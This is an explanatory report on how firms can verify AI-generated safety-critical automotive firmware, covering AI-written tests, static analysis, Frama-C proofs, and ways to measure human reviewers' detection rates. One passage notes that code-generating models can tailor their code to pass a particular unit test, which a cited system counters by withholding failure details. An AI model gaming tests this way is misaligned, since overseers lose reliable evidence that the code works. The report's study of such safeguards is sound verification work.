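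Having a different model review the code might help more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of reviews because their origin was uncertain.

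The benefit of a second model may also shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer.

Using a different model as the reviewer does not supply missing information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. This is true for errors of intent, though a model can recognize a memory error without knowing what the program is for. A firm would probably gain more by giving its AI reviewer the battery maker's specification than by adding a second reviewer that also lacks it.

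### Why AI-written tests can repeat the error

The expected result in a test should come from the requirement, but a model that has just written the code tends to infer it from the code. Its tests can therefore pass even when the code is wrong, as with the engine check that wrongly rejects 6000.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They collected faulty solutions to small Python tasks from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the models write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Giving a model both the description and the code worked barely better than giving it only the code.

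The usual measure of test quality is coverage, the share of code the tests run. It would not have revealed the difference, because a test can run a line and still check for the wrong result. In both arrangements, the tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average for every model. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that coverage was only weakly related to bug detection when models wrote tests from faulty code.

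The detection rates depend heavily on the set-up. Konstantinou and colleagues left out the faults that were easiest to detect and used smaller models, so a current leading model should do better. But other studies also found low rates. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the individual tests that models wrote from faulty code exposed the fault. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that AI-written test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received both a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the fault.

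*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports contrary evidence. AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the models because they received relevant context from each project and wrote tests for use when someone fixes a bug, whereas the human tests were general-purpose. Still, it shows that models can write good tests when they have the right information.

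A firm can keep the code from influencing the tests by having a model write the tests from the requirement in a new session, before any code exists. A person can then check the expected results at the limits of the input range. This doesn't help if the requirement is ambiguous, because the model may misread it the same way when writing the tests and the code.

A model can also tailor its code to a particular test. *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that generates C++ for adaptive cruise control and checks it with a compiler, static analysis, unit tests and a driving simulator. When a unit test fails, the system withholds the details from the model to prevent this tailoring.

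Some tests, such as fuzzing, need no expected result. In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, researchers fuzzed AI-written firmware on an emulator by sending it random and malformed data and watching for overflows and missed deadlines. Fuzzing doesn't depend on how the model interpreted the requirement, but it would miss an engine check that wrongly rejects 6000 without causing either fault. The researchers report that their system repaired 92.4% of the vulnerabilities it identified, which excludes any it missed.

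### What a sound analyzer can prove

Many static analysis tools look for patterns that often indicate an error, and miss some real errors. A sound analyzer accounts for every possible run of the program, so if it reports no overflow, none can occur, as long as its assumptions about the processor and the inputs are correct. But it also raises an alarm whenever it can't rule an error out, so some of its alarms are false.

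In the torque function, the number of steps is at most 65,535 when it arrives and at most 600 after the plausibility check. The function then multiplies it by 100, so the result is at most 60,000. A 32-bit number can hold more than four billion, so the multiplication can't overflow. An analyzer can apply this kind of reasoning to every line of a large program. In 2003, a sound analyzer called Astrée proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors such as overflows or out-of-bounds array accesses.

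Stack-depth tools can likewise calculate an upper bound on stack use, and would have reported the possible overflow on the controller with 1,024 bytes of stack. Other tools can bound a task's running time if they have an accurate model of the processor. For these errors, a sound tool is a better safeguard than a human reviewer, and a firm has little reason to spend its reviewers' time on them.

Even a sound analyzer can't detect the torque function's scaling error, and it may also miss the torn read. An analyzer that assumes the function runs without interruption won't flag the copy, and one that handles interrupts needs a list of them. If the engineer who sets it up leaves out the interrupt that stores the torque limit, the tool will miss the torn read, just as a reviewer who doesn't know about that interrupt would.

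### Proving a function against its contract

To prove that a C function meets its specification, engineers can write the specification as a contract in ACSL, a notation that sits in the program's comments. The free tool Frama-C then tries to prove that the function fulfils it. Here is a contract for a simplified version of the torque function, with torque in thousandths of a newton-metre:

```c
/*@ requires steps <= 600;
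    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \result <= request;
    ensures  \result <= 50 * steps;
    ensures  \result == request || \result == 50 * steps; */
uint32_t Limit(uint32_t request, uint16_t steps)
{
    const uint32_t limit = 100UL * steps;
    return (request < limit) ? request : limit;
}
```

The calling code must satisfy the `requires` line, and `assigns \nothing` means the function must not change any outside data. Under the `ensures` lines, the result must not exceed the request or the battery's limit, and it must equal one of them.

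The contract uses the correct step of 50, but the code still uses 100. Frama-C works backwards from the `ensures` lines to what must hold at the start, and passes the resulting statements to an automatic solver. Because the function returns any request below the code's limit unchanged, the solver would have to prove that every request below 100 × steps is also at most 50 × steps, which is false. With 200 steps, for example, the function returns a request of 15,000 although the battery's limit is 10,000. The proof fails, which gives the engineer a reason to check the constant.

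If someone changes the constant in the code to 50, the proof succeeds for all roughly 2.6 trillion permitted input combinations, more than any set of tests could cover.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the contract also believed that a step was 0.1 newton-metres, and so wrote 100 into the contract. The faulty function then fulfils its contract, and the tool proves that it does. The proof is sound, but the motor can still produce twice the permitted torque.

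An incomplete contract is just as dangerous. Without the last `ensures` line, a function that always returned zero would pass verification, and the motor would never turn. The proof also does not show that the function receives the right values. If a torn read turns 256 steps into 511, the proved function will correctly calculate the limit for 511.

### AI-generated C with proofs

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* applies formal proof to real vehicle software. A team from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the truck group TRATON wrote contracts for two modules in Scania trucks. One warns the driver when steering fluid is low, and the other blocks gear changes that could make an electric vehicle's motor spin too fast. Frama-C proved all 80 statements it generated for the engineers' version of the steering module and all 86 for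 the gearbox module.

The work took about two person-weeks per module. The steering module has 88 lines of C and 271 lines of specifications, some of which engineers can reuse in other modules. A reviewer who checks the specifications instead of the code may therefore have more to read.

The researchers also found that a generated module could fulfill its contracts and still call a function it should never use, or read a variable before it was set. They built an additional checker for such cases. Two language models produced code that passed all the checks, although the tools could not verify the generated versions of one module.

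Writing the contracts takes most of the effort, so researchers have tried to automate that too. In *AutoACSL*, Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) have a model write contracts for existing C code and revise them until Frama-C can prove them. Their method raised the share of complete proofs by between 24.7% and 51.7%, depending on the model, compared with showing the model only the code. But contracts derived from code tend to describe what the code does, even if the code is wrong. For the faulty torque function, a model could easily write a contract with 100 in it, and the proof would succeed.

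In *AutoICE* (2025), a model generates both the C code and its contract from a written requirement. If the model misreads the requirement, the same error can appear in both, just as it can with AI-written tests. Earlier research also used only a small number of code samples, according to *CASP* (2025), which collects verified C programs for such studies.

Proof is therefore most convincing when someone other than the model writes or carefully checks the contract, using the original requirement and the datasheets. A firm can then reasonably shift some reading time from the code to the contract.

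### Must a person read every line?

The traditional view in safety-critical work is that other checks cannot replace the human reviewer. Tests, analyzers and proofs all depend on someone having thought of the relevant behaviour or type of error. A qualified person who reads the code can question the requirement itself, and may ask what happens when a sensor freezes even though nobody wrote that case down. Reading the code also means that the person who approves the change knows what they are approving.

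The case for keeping the human reviewer is weaker if it rests on finding errors. A person can read every line and still miss the error, and tools are better at finding overflows and bounding stack use. Reading also takes hours that a qualified engineer could spend comparing the requirement with the hardware. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* supports fully automated review only for narrow, low-consequence changes. For other changes, it recommends that an accountable person keep the final decision, which is a weaker requirement than having that person read every line.

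Robert C. Martin, author of *Clean Code*, took the opposite position in July 2026. He wrote that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because reading it would cancel the gain in productivity. Instead, the agents had to satisfy unit tests, other tests written as plain-language examples, quality metrics, coverage targets and mutation testing. According to *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026), Martin later retreated from some of this.

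Mutation testing is the most demanding of these constraints. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and checks whether a test fails each time. This exposes careless tests, but not a misreading of the requirement that the code and its tests share. If the code and its test both wrongly reject 6000, a mutation that accepts 6000 will make the test fail, and the tool will count this as a success. Martin's constraints are therefore strong when someone has worked out the expected results independently of the agent, and much weaker otherwise.

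Seemann, a programmer and author, at first objected that nobody can know whether unread code is correct, but conceded that reading was never foolproof either. On this view, an AI-run process has to be better than the human one, not perfect, and nothing in principle prevents that, though Seemann doesn't claim it has happened yet. The remaining difficulty is liability, because a court can punish the person who signed off on a release but not the language model.

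It is fair to compare other checks with human reviewers, but a firm that relies on this comparison needs to know the error rates of both. A firm that makes ordinary software can release a change, count the failures and adjust, but a brake manufacturer can't responsibly collect evidence that way.

A more cautious position is to keep AI out of the code with the highest safety rating. This code is often a small part of a product, so people could write it themselves and still keep most of the time AI saves elsewhere. Writing it would also keep engineers in practice. Nobody has published detection rates for any combination of these checks on AI-generated ASIL D code, and a firm that can't estimate the risk has a good reason to avoid it.

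But a ban would not remove the risk from lower-rated AI-generated code on the same processor, and people make mistakes in ASIL D code too. It could also exclude AI from the code where the other checks are strongest, since the highest-rated functions are the most likely to have precise requirements and a budget for proof. The narrower rule suggested earlier, which limits AI to units that a tool can prove, would avoid this if people write the contracts from the original documents. Engineers would still have to check the timing, the interrupts and the contracts.

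## How to measure what a review misses and make it catch more

Where tests and proofs can't replace human reviewers, a firm needs to know how many errors those reviewers catch. Most firms record things that are easier to count, such as who approved a change, what share of changes were reviewed (review coverage), and how many review comments there were. All of these records can look good even when reviewers miss every serious error.

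### Counting activity instead of errors

Comment counts reveal little about whether review prevents defects, as a large experiment at Meta shows. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial on more than 15,000 changes that a model had rated as especially likely to cause an incident. For half of them, the review tool assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without an expert's approval. Comments rose by about 6% and revisions by 5%, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The time from publishing a change to merging it grew by less than half a percent. These results are encouraging, but Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that such counts "do not directly measure defect prevention". They don't distinguish a comment that prevents an outage from one about a variable name.

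Counting an AI reviewer's findings has the same weakness. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examines 111 reports by an AI reviewer, with 508 findings in total. Only five reports were clean, although the reviewer's instructions described a clean report as the usual result. Nobody had a list of the actual defects, so the researchers couldn't tell how many findings were correct or how many defects the reviewer had missed.

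Blocking a bad change doesn't prove that a reviewer found what was wrong with it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) compares AI reviewers on 31 changes with known security flaws. CodeRabbit, a commercial product, blocked 24 of the changes but identified the flaw in only 16. Another system, PRGuard, blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22, so counting only blocked changes would rank CodeRabbit higher even though it identified fewer flaws. CodeRabbit had the most trouble with the 14 changes where the flaw was a missing safeguard. It blocked 9 of them and identified the flaw in 3.

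A person can make the same mistake. If a reviewer sends back the electric vehicle's torque function because of an unclear name, the developer will fix the name and resubmit the function with the scaling error still in it. A firm should therefore credit a reviewer with catching an error only if the reviewer identifies it.

### Detection rate and escape rate

The detection rate is the share of errors in the code that a review finds, and the escape rate is the share it misses. To calculate either, a firm must decide which errors the review should have caught. If the code misses a real-time deadline and nobody gave the reviewer a timing measurement, the firm might not count the error against the reviewer, but it should still count it against the review process.

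A firm usually knows how many errors its reviewers found, but not how many there were. It can estimate the total by adding errors that turn up later, but until they do, the detection rate will look too high. If reviewers find 30 errors and testing reveals another 10, the detection rate appears to be 75%. If 10 more turn up after a year on the road, it falls to 60%. For software that stays in vehicles for ten years or more, the firm would have to wait a long time for a reliable figure.

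An overall rate can also hide a serious weakness. Reviewers who catch 90% of coding slips but only 10% of unit errors could have a respectable average. Separate rates for each class of error, and for AI-generated and human-written code, are more useful.

### What reviews of human-written code have found

Past estimates of detection rates vary widely, and all come from human-written code. Fagan's figure, 82% of known defects at IBM, is at the high end. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analyzed 308 inspections by industrial engineers. Individuals found about 53% of the faults on average, and two-person teams found 76%.

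Reviewers with little knowledge of the project can do much worse. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) asked people to review three changes from an open-source Java project. The 22 participants who worked without a special tool found an average of 12% of the known defects, and only five of the 22 found any. They were outsiders, and participants spent an average of 18 minutes on the reviews, so this is a poor estimate for an experienced team, but it shows that a completed review can find very few of the defects.

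Most of what reviewers find concerns maintainability, or how easily people can understand and change the code. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews of C and C++ code and 371 from 23 student reviews of Java code. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers at Microsoft reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that the reviews were less about defects than expected. *The End of Code Review* cites Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, as concluding that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind.

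The 75% figure is the share of reviewers' findings that concern maintainability. It doesn't show that reviewers miss most functional errors, though people often read it that way. Suppose reviewers find 24 maintainability problems and 8 functional errors, so that three-quarters of their findings concern maintainability. If the code contained 10 functional errors, they caught 80% of them. If it contained 40, they caught only 20%. Reviewers may also find few functional errors because developers tested the code before the review and had already removed many of them.

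Maintainability findings are valuable in firmware that a team will support for a decade, but they are a weak reason to call review the final safeguard against a wrong torque limit. These figures also may not hold for AI-generated code, which may contain different kinds of errors.

### Planting known errors

Seeding solves the problem of the unknown total by adding a known number of errors on purpose. If a firm plants 20 errors and its reviewers find 15, they have caught 75% of the planted errors. If they also found 12 real errors, and these were as easy to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 12 / 0.75 = 16 real errors, of which about 4 remain.

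Twenty errors give only a rough estimate. If a review finds 15 of the 20, its true detection rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so the 12 real errors could be part of a total of 13 to 24.

The estimate also depends on which errors engineers plant. A tool can easily swap a "less than" for a "greater than", but reviewers who catch such swaps may still miss a torn read. The best errors to plant are probably similar to ones the firm's coding assistant has made, especially ones that passed static analysis and the tests. Engineers can plant these in other functions, and should run each one on hardware or an emulator to confirm that it causes a failure.

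How often the firm plants errors also matters, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If every fifth change contains one, reviewers will become more alert than they are in normal work. A team that reviews 50 changes a week could plant one error a week, but would need 20 weeks to collect 20 results.

The obvious danger is that a planted error reaches the product. A firm can guard against this in several steps:

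1. Someone outside the review team makes the faulty change in a separate copy of the project, from which nobody can build a release.
2. That person records the faulty lines in a register that reviewers can't see.
3. The change appears in the reviewer's normal queue, but approving it doesn't merge it into the real project.
4. As soon as the reviewer decides, the tool reveals the error and withdraws the change.
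5. Before each release, an automatic check compares the product's code with the register and stops the release if it finds a match.

The firm should also keep the copy away from its coding assistant, which might otherwise use the faulty code as an example.

Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately flawed changes without their consent. The researchers said they had made sure none of the changes were merged, but the maintainers objected to being tested this way. If a firm used the results to punish individual reviewers, they would probably learn to flag everything.

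Alternatively, the firm can have reviewers examine old changes whose errors it has since discovered. This adds no new errors, but the reviewers must not have seen the changes before, and old changes may predate the current coding assistant.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. In a code review, two people search separately, and an error that both find counts as recaptured.

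Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is 2 × 10 = 20. The general formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

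The formula assumes that the reviewers search independently. Now suppose both start by reading the same AI summary, which directs them to the same places, and that 9 errors appear on both lists:

| | Separate searches | Same AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Found by one reviewer | 12 | 12 |
| Found by the other | 10 | 10 |
| Found by both | 6 | 9 |
| Different errors found | 16 | 13 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 13.3 |
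| Errors apparently left | 4 | 0.3 |

Together the reviewers have found fewer errors, but the estimate suggests that they have found nearly all of them. If the code really contains 20 errors, they have missed 7, and the firm would be more confident about releasing code that has more errors left in it.

There is a realistic risk that reviewers will share a summary. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes a trial of AI-assisted reviews at WirelessCar, a company that makes software for connected vehicles. Developers generally preferred a review led by the AI, especially when a change was large or unfamiliar. A firm would also most want to estimate what reviewers missed in those changes.

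The estimate can be too low even without a shared summary, because some errors are harder to find than others. If both reviewers find the same 10 easy errors and neither has the datasheet needed to see another 10, the formula gives a total of 10. The estimate is too high if the firm asks one reviewer to check the logic and the other to check the hardware. Their lists may then share only one error, and the formula would give 12 × 10 / 1 = 120. Dividing the work may be a good way to find errors, but it makes the estimate useless.

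El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 combinations of reviewer skill and error difficulty to see which version of the method best indicates when code needs another inspection. Chapman's correction performed best. It adds one to each of the three counts before applying the formula, then subtracts one from the result. Using it led to better decisions than never repeating an inspection, which was the usual practice. But it corrects only for small numbers, not for shared information. With the AI summary, it gives 13 × 11 / 10 − 1 = 13.3, which is as falsely reassuring as the earlier estimate.

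A firm that uses capture-recapture should therefore have both reviewers submit their lists before they see each other's comments or any AI review. It can check the estimate by planting errors in the code. If the method estimates that no errors remain but both reviewers missed three planted ones, the estimate is wrong.

### Measures that might raise the detection rate

No published study appears to have tested any of the measures below by counting the errors reviewers catch in AI-generated embedded code. Studies of AI-generated code in ordinary software have included a few of them.

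| Measure | Main cost | Tested with AI-generated code? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the requirement before the code | A few minutes per change | No |
| Checklist for hardware and timing | A few minutes per change, and keeping the list current | No |
| Limit on the size of a change | More changes to manage | No |
| Two separate reviewers | Twice the reading time | No |
| Recording the prompt | Almost nothing | Only how reviewers use it, on code labeled as AI-generated |
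| Showing where the risk is | Building and checking a risk model | Only practitioners' opinions of a design |

The best evidence is for using **two separate reviewers**, though all of it comes from human-written code. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) compared inspection methods while professional developers built a commercial product. Two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found little more than two. In Hatton's data, individuals missed 47% of faults, so two people working independently would together miss about 22% and find 78%. The two actually found 76%.

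The two reviewers may not need a meeting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes research from the 1990s in which people found most defects while preparing alone, and inspections with and without meetings did not differ significantly. A firm could spend the meeting time on the second reading instead. A second reading still doubles the reading time, so it makes most sense for the code with the highest safety rating.

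Reviewers might reduce anchoring with little effort by reading the requirement and noting the expected results before they open the code. The evidence for this is indirect. In three comparisons with a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, inspection teams found more defects when each member read the code from a set perspective, such as a tester's, than when they used a checklist. Reading from a set perspective, like noting the expected results first, gives the reviewer a task beyond looking for anything odd.

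Checklists have a weaker record than their popularity suggests, as Hatton found no evidence that they significantly improved inspections. A general list may only remind experienced engineers of what they already check. A list for firmware could instead ask questions that the changed lines can't answer:

- Which interrupts write to the data that this function reads?
- Which document gives the scale of each raw value?
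- Has anyone measured the task's running time since the change?
- How much of the stack does the deepest chain of calls now use?
- What happens if a sensor keeps sending the same plausible value?

Reviewers can't just tick a box if they have to name a document or a measurement. Requiring this seems more promising than using a general list, but it needs to be tested separately.

There is a stronger case for limiting the size of a change to save reading time than to catch more errors. In an experiment with professionals and graduate students, splitting a mixed change into separate parts reduced the number of false reports, but reviewers did not find more defects. Complexity may matter more than length. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 people each reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a suggested revision to it.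 They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, so a firm might do better to limit the complexity of generated functions than their length. Labeling the revision as the work of a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

Recording the prompt takes almost no effort and lets a reviewer see what the developer asked for. Khojah and colleagues observed that some reviewers mistake the prompt for the requirement, so the review tool should show the approved requirement above the prompt. The record may be most valuable after an error escapes, when the firm can use it to find out which model wrote the code and calculate a separate escape rate for AI-generated code.

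### Showing reviewers where the risk is

An agent presents its easy and difficult code with equal confidence, so a reviewer can't tell which parts need the most time. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked 17 practitioners what made it hard to review AI-generated changes across several files. When they voted on which groups of problems were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust. Seven of the practitioners then helped design a tool that would show risk at the points where reviewers decide what to read.

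The design has three levels. The first is an overview that explains the whole change with diagrams and a guided tour. The next level rates the risk of each file and line, and a second AI, called the judge, marks possible problems with red, yellow or green lights. The last level divides the change into chunks, the smallest sets of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program, and links each chunk to the relevant part of the prompt.

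Gullstrand Heander and colleagues showed practitioners a video of a prototype and analyzed 43 responses, after discarding 54 others that a language model appeared to have written. Respondents rated the three levels 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5 on average, with the chunks rated highest. Sixty-three percent expected the tool to reduce their overall review effort, and the same share expected it to help them make better merge decisions. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody used the prototype to review a real change, and the study did not measure whether people found more errors. The expected reduction in effort is also an ambiguous result for a safety check, because reviewers could save effort by skipping code that the tool wrongly marks green.

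The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence that risk information can help, though it used human-written code. The 26 people who saw risk ratings, based on the code author's experience and the history of each file and function, found an average of 30% of the known defects, and 13 of them found at least one. The 22 people without a tool found an average of 12%. But Yu and colleagues deliberately chose changes for which the ratings were accurate, so the result shows the benefit of correct warnings, and wrong ones could direct reviewers away from the error.

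The right way to rate risk is unclear. The design by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues rates a line as riskier if people have rarely changed it. The tool in Yu and colleagues' experiment treats frequent changes and past bugs as warning signs, so the two could give the same file opposite ratings. Neither approach accounts for what the code controls, and an author's experience means little when the author is a model. For firmware, a better starting point would be the function's ASIL, whether it shares data with an interrupt, and whether it depends on values from a datasheet.

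Another problem with the AI judge is that two reviewers who follow its traffic-light risk ratings will tend to find and miss the same errors. A firm could show the ratings to only one reviewer.

Meta also uses risk ratings to replace human review of low-risk changes with automated checks, so that reviewers have more time for risky ones (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). In safety-rated code, every unit still needs verification, but the ratings could help decide which parts get a second reviewer.

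### An experiment to supply the missing number

ISO 26262 lets a firm claim high confidence in detecting a tool's errors without measuring how often its reviewers detect them. An experiment could measure that rate. The closest existing design is the 385-participant experiment, which varied the label and the complexity of the code and included both correct and incorrect revisions. It measured whether people accepted a suggested revision, but an experiment on firmware would have to measure whether qualified engineers can find an error that nobody has pointed out.

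The participants should be engineers whose employers already trust them to review safety-rated code. They would review C functions that a current model wrote for a real controller, with access to the requirement, the datasheets and the surrounding project. Every function would first have to pass the compiler, static analysis and the supplied tests, because the errors that remain after those checks are the ones a reviewer has to find in practice.

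The planted errors would fall into five classes: a mistake visible in the changed lines, a conflict with another file, a wrong value from a datasheet, a misread requirement, and a missing response to a fault. The researchers could test missed deadlines and stack overflows separately by giving only some engineers the timing and stack measurements. They would randomly label each function as written by an AI or by a colleague. The colleague's seniority would always be the same, since reviewers judge junior engineers' code more harshly. The engineers would agree in advance to a study that includes some false information and learn the truth afterwards.

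Workload would vary too. In some weeks the engineers would have enough time to read all the code at 200 lines an hour, and in others they would have three times as much code in the same hours. Two assessors who don't know the label would count an error as caught only if the engineer had identified it. They would also count false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

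Such a study would be large. If 100 engineers each review 80 functions of about 100 lines, and 8 of the 80 contain a planted error, the study would produce 800 reviews of faulty code, or 400 under each label. That is just enough to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 60%. Each of the five classes would have 160 reviews, enough to estimate its detection rate to within about 8 percentage points. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because reviews by the same person tend to be similar. At 200 lines an hour, the reading would take up to 4,000 hours, more than two years of work for one person.

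Recruitment could be harder than the analysis. Yu and colleagues wanted 106 participants, and 161 people signed up, but only 48 produced usable results. Several carmakers and suppliers would probably have to contribute engineers. Even then, one faulty function in ten is more than most reviewers see in practice, so the measured detection rate would probably be higher than the rate in everyday work.

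A single firm could start smaller by giving ten of its reviewers six planted errors each over several months. With these 60 results, it could estimate its overall detection rate to within about 13 percentage points. That is too imprecise to compare labels or classes of error, but it could show that a claim of "high" confidence is wrong.
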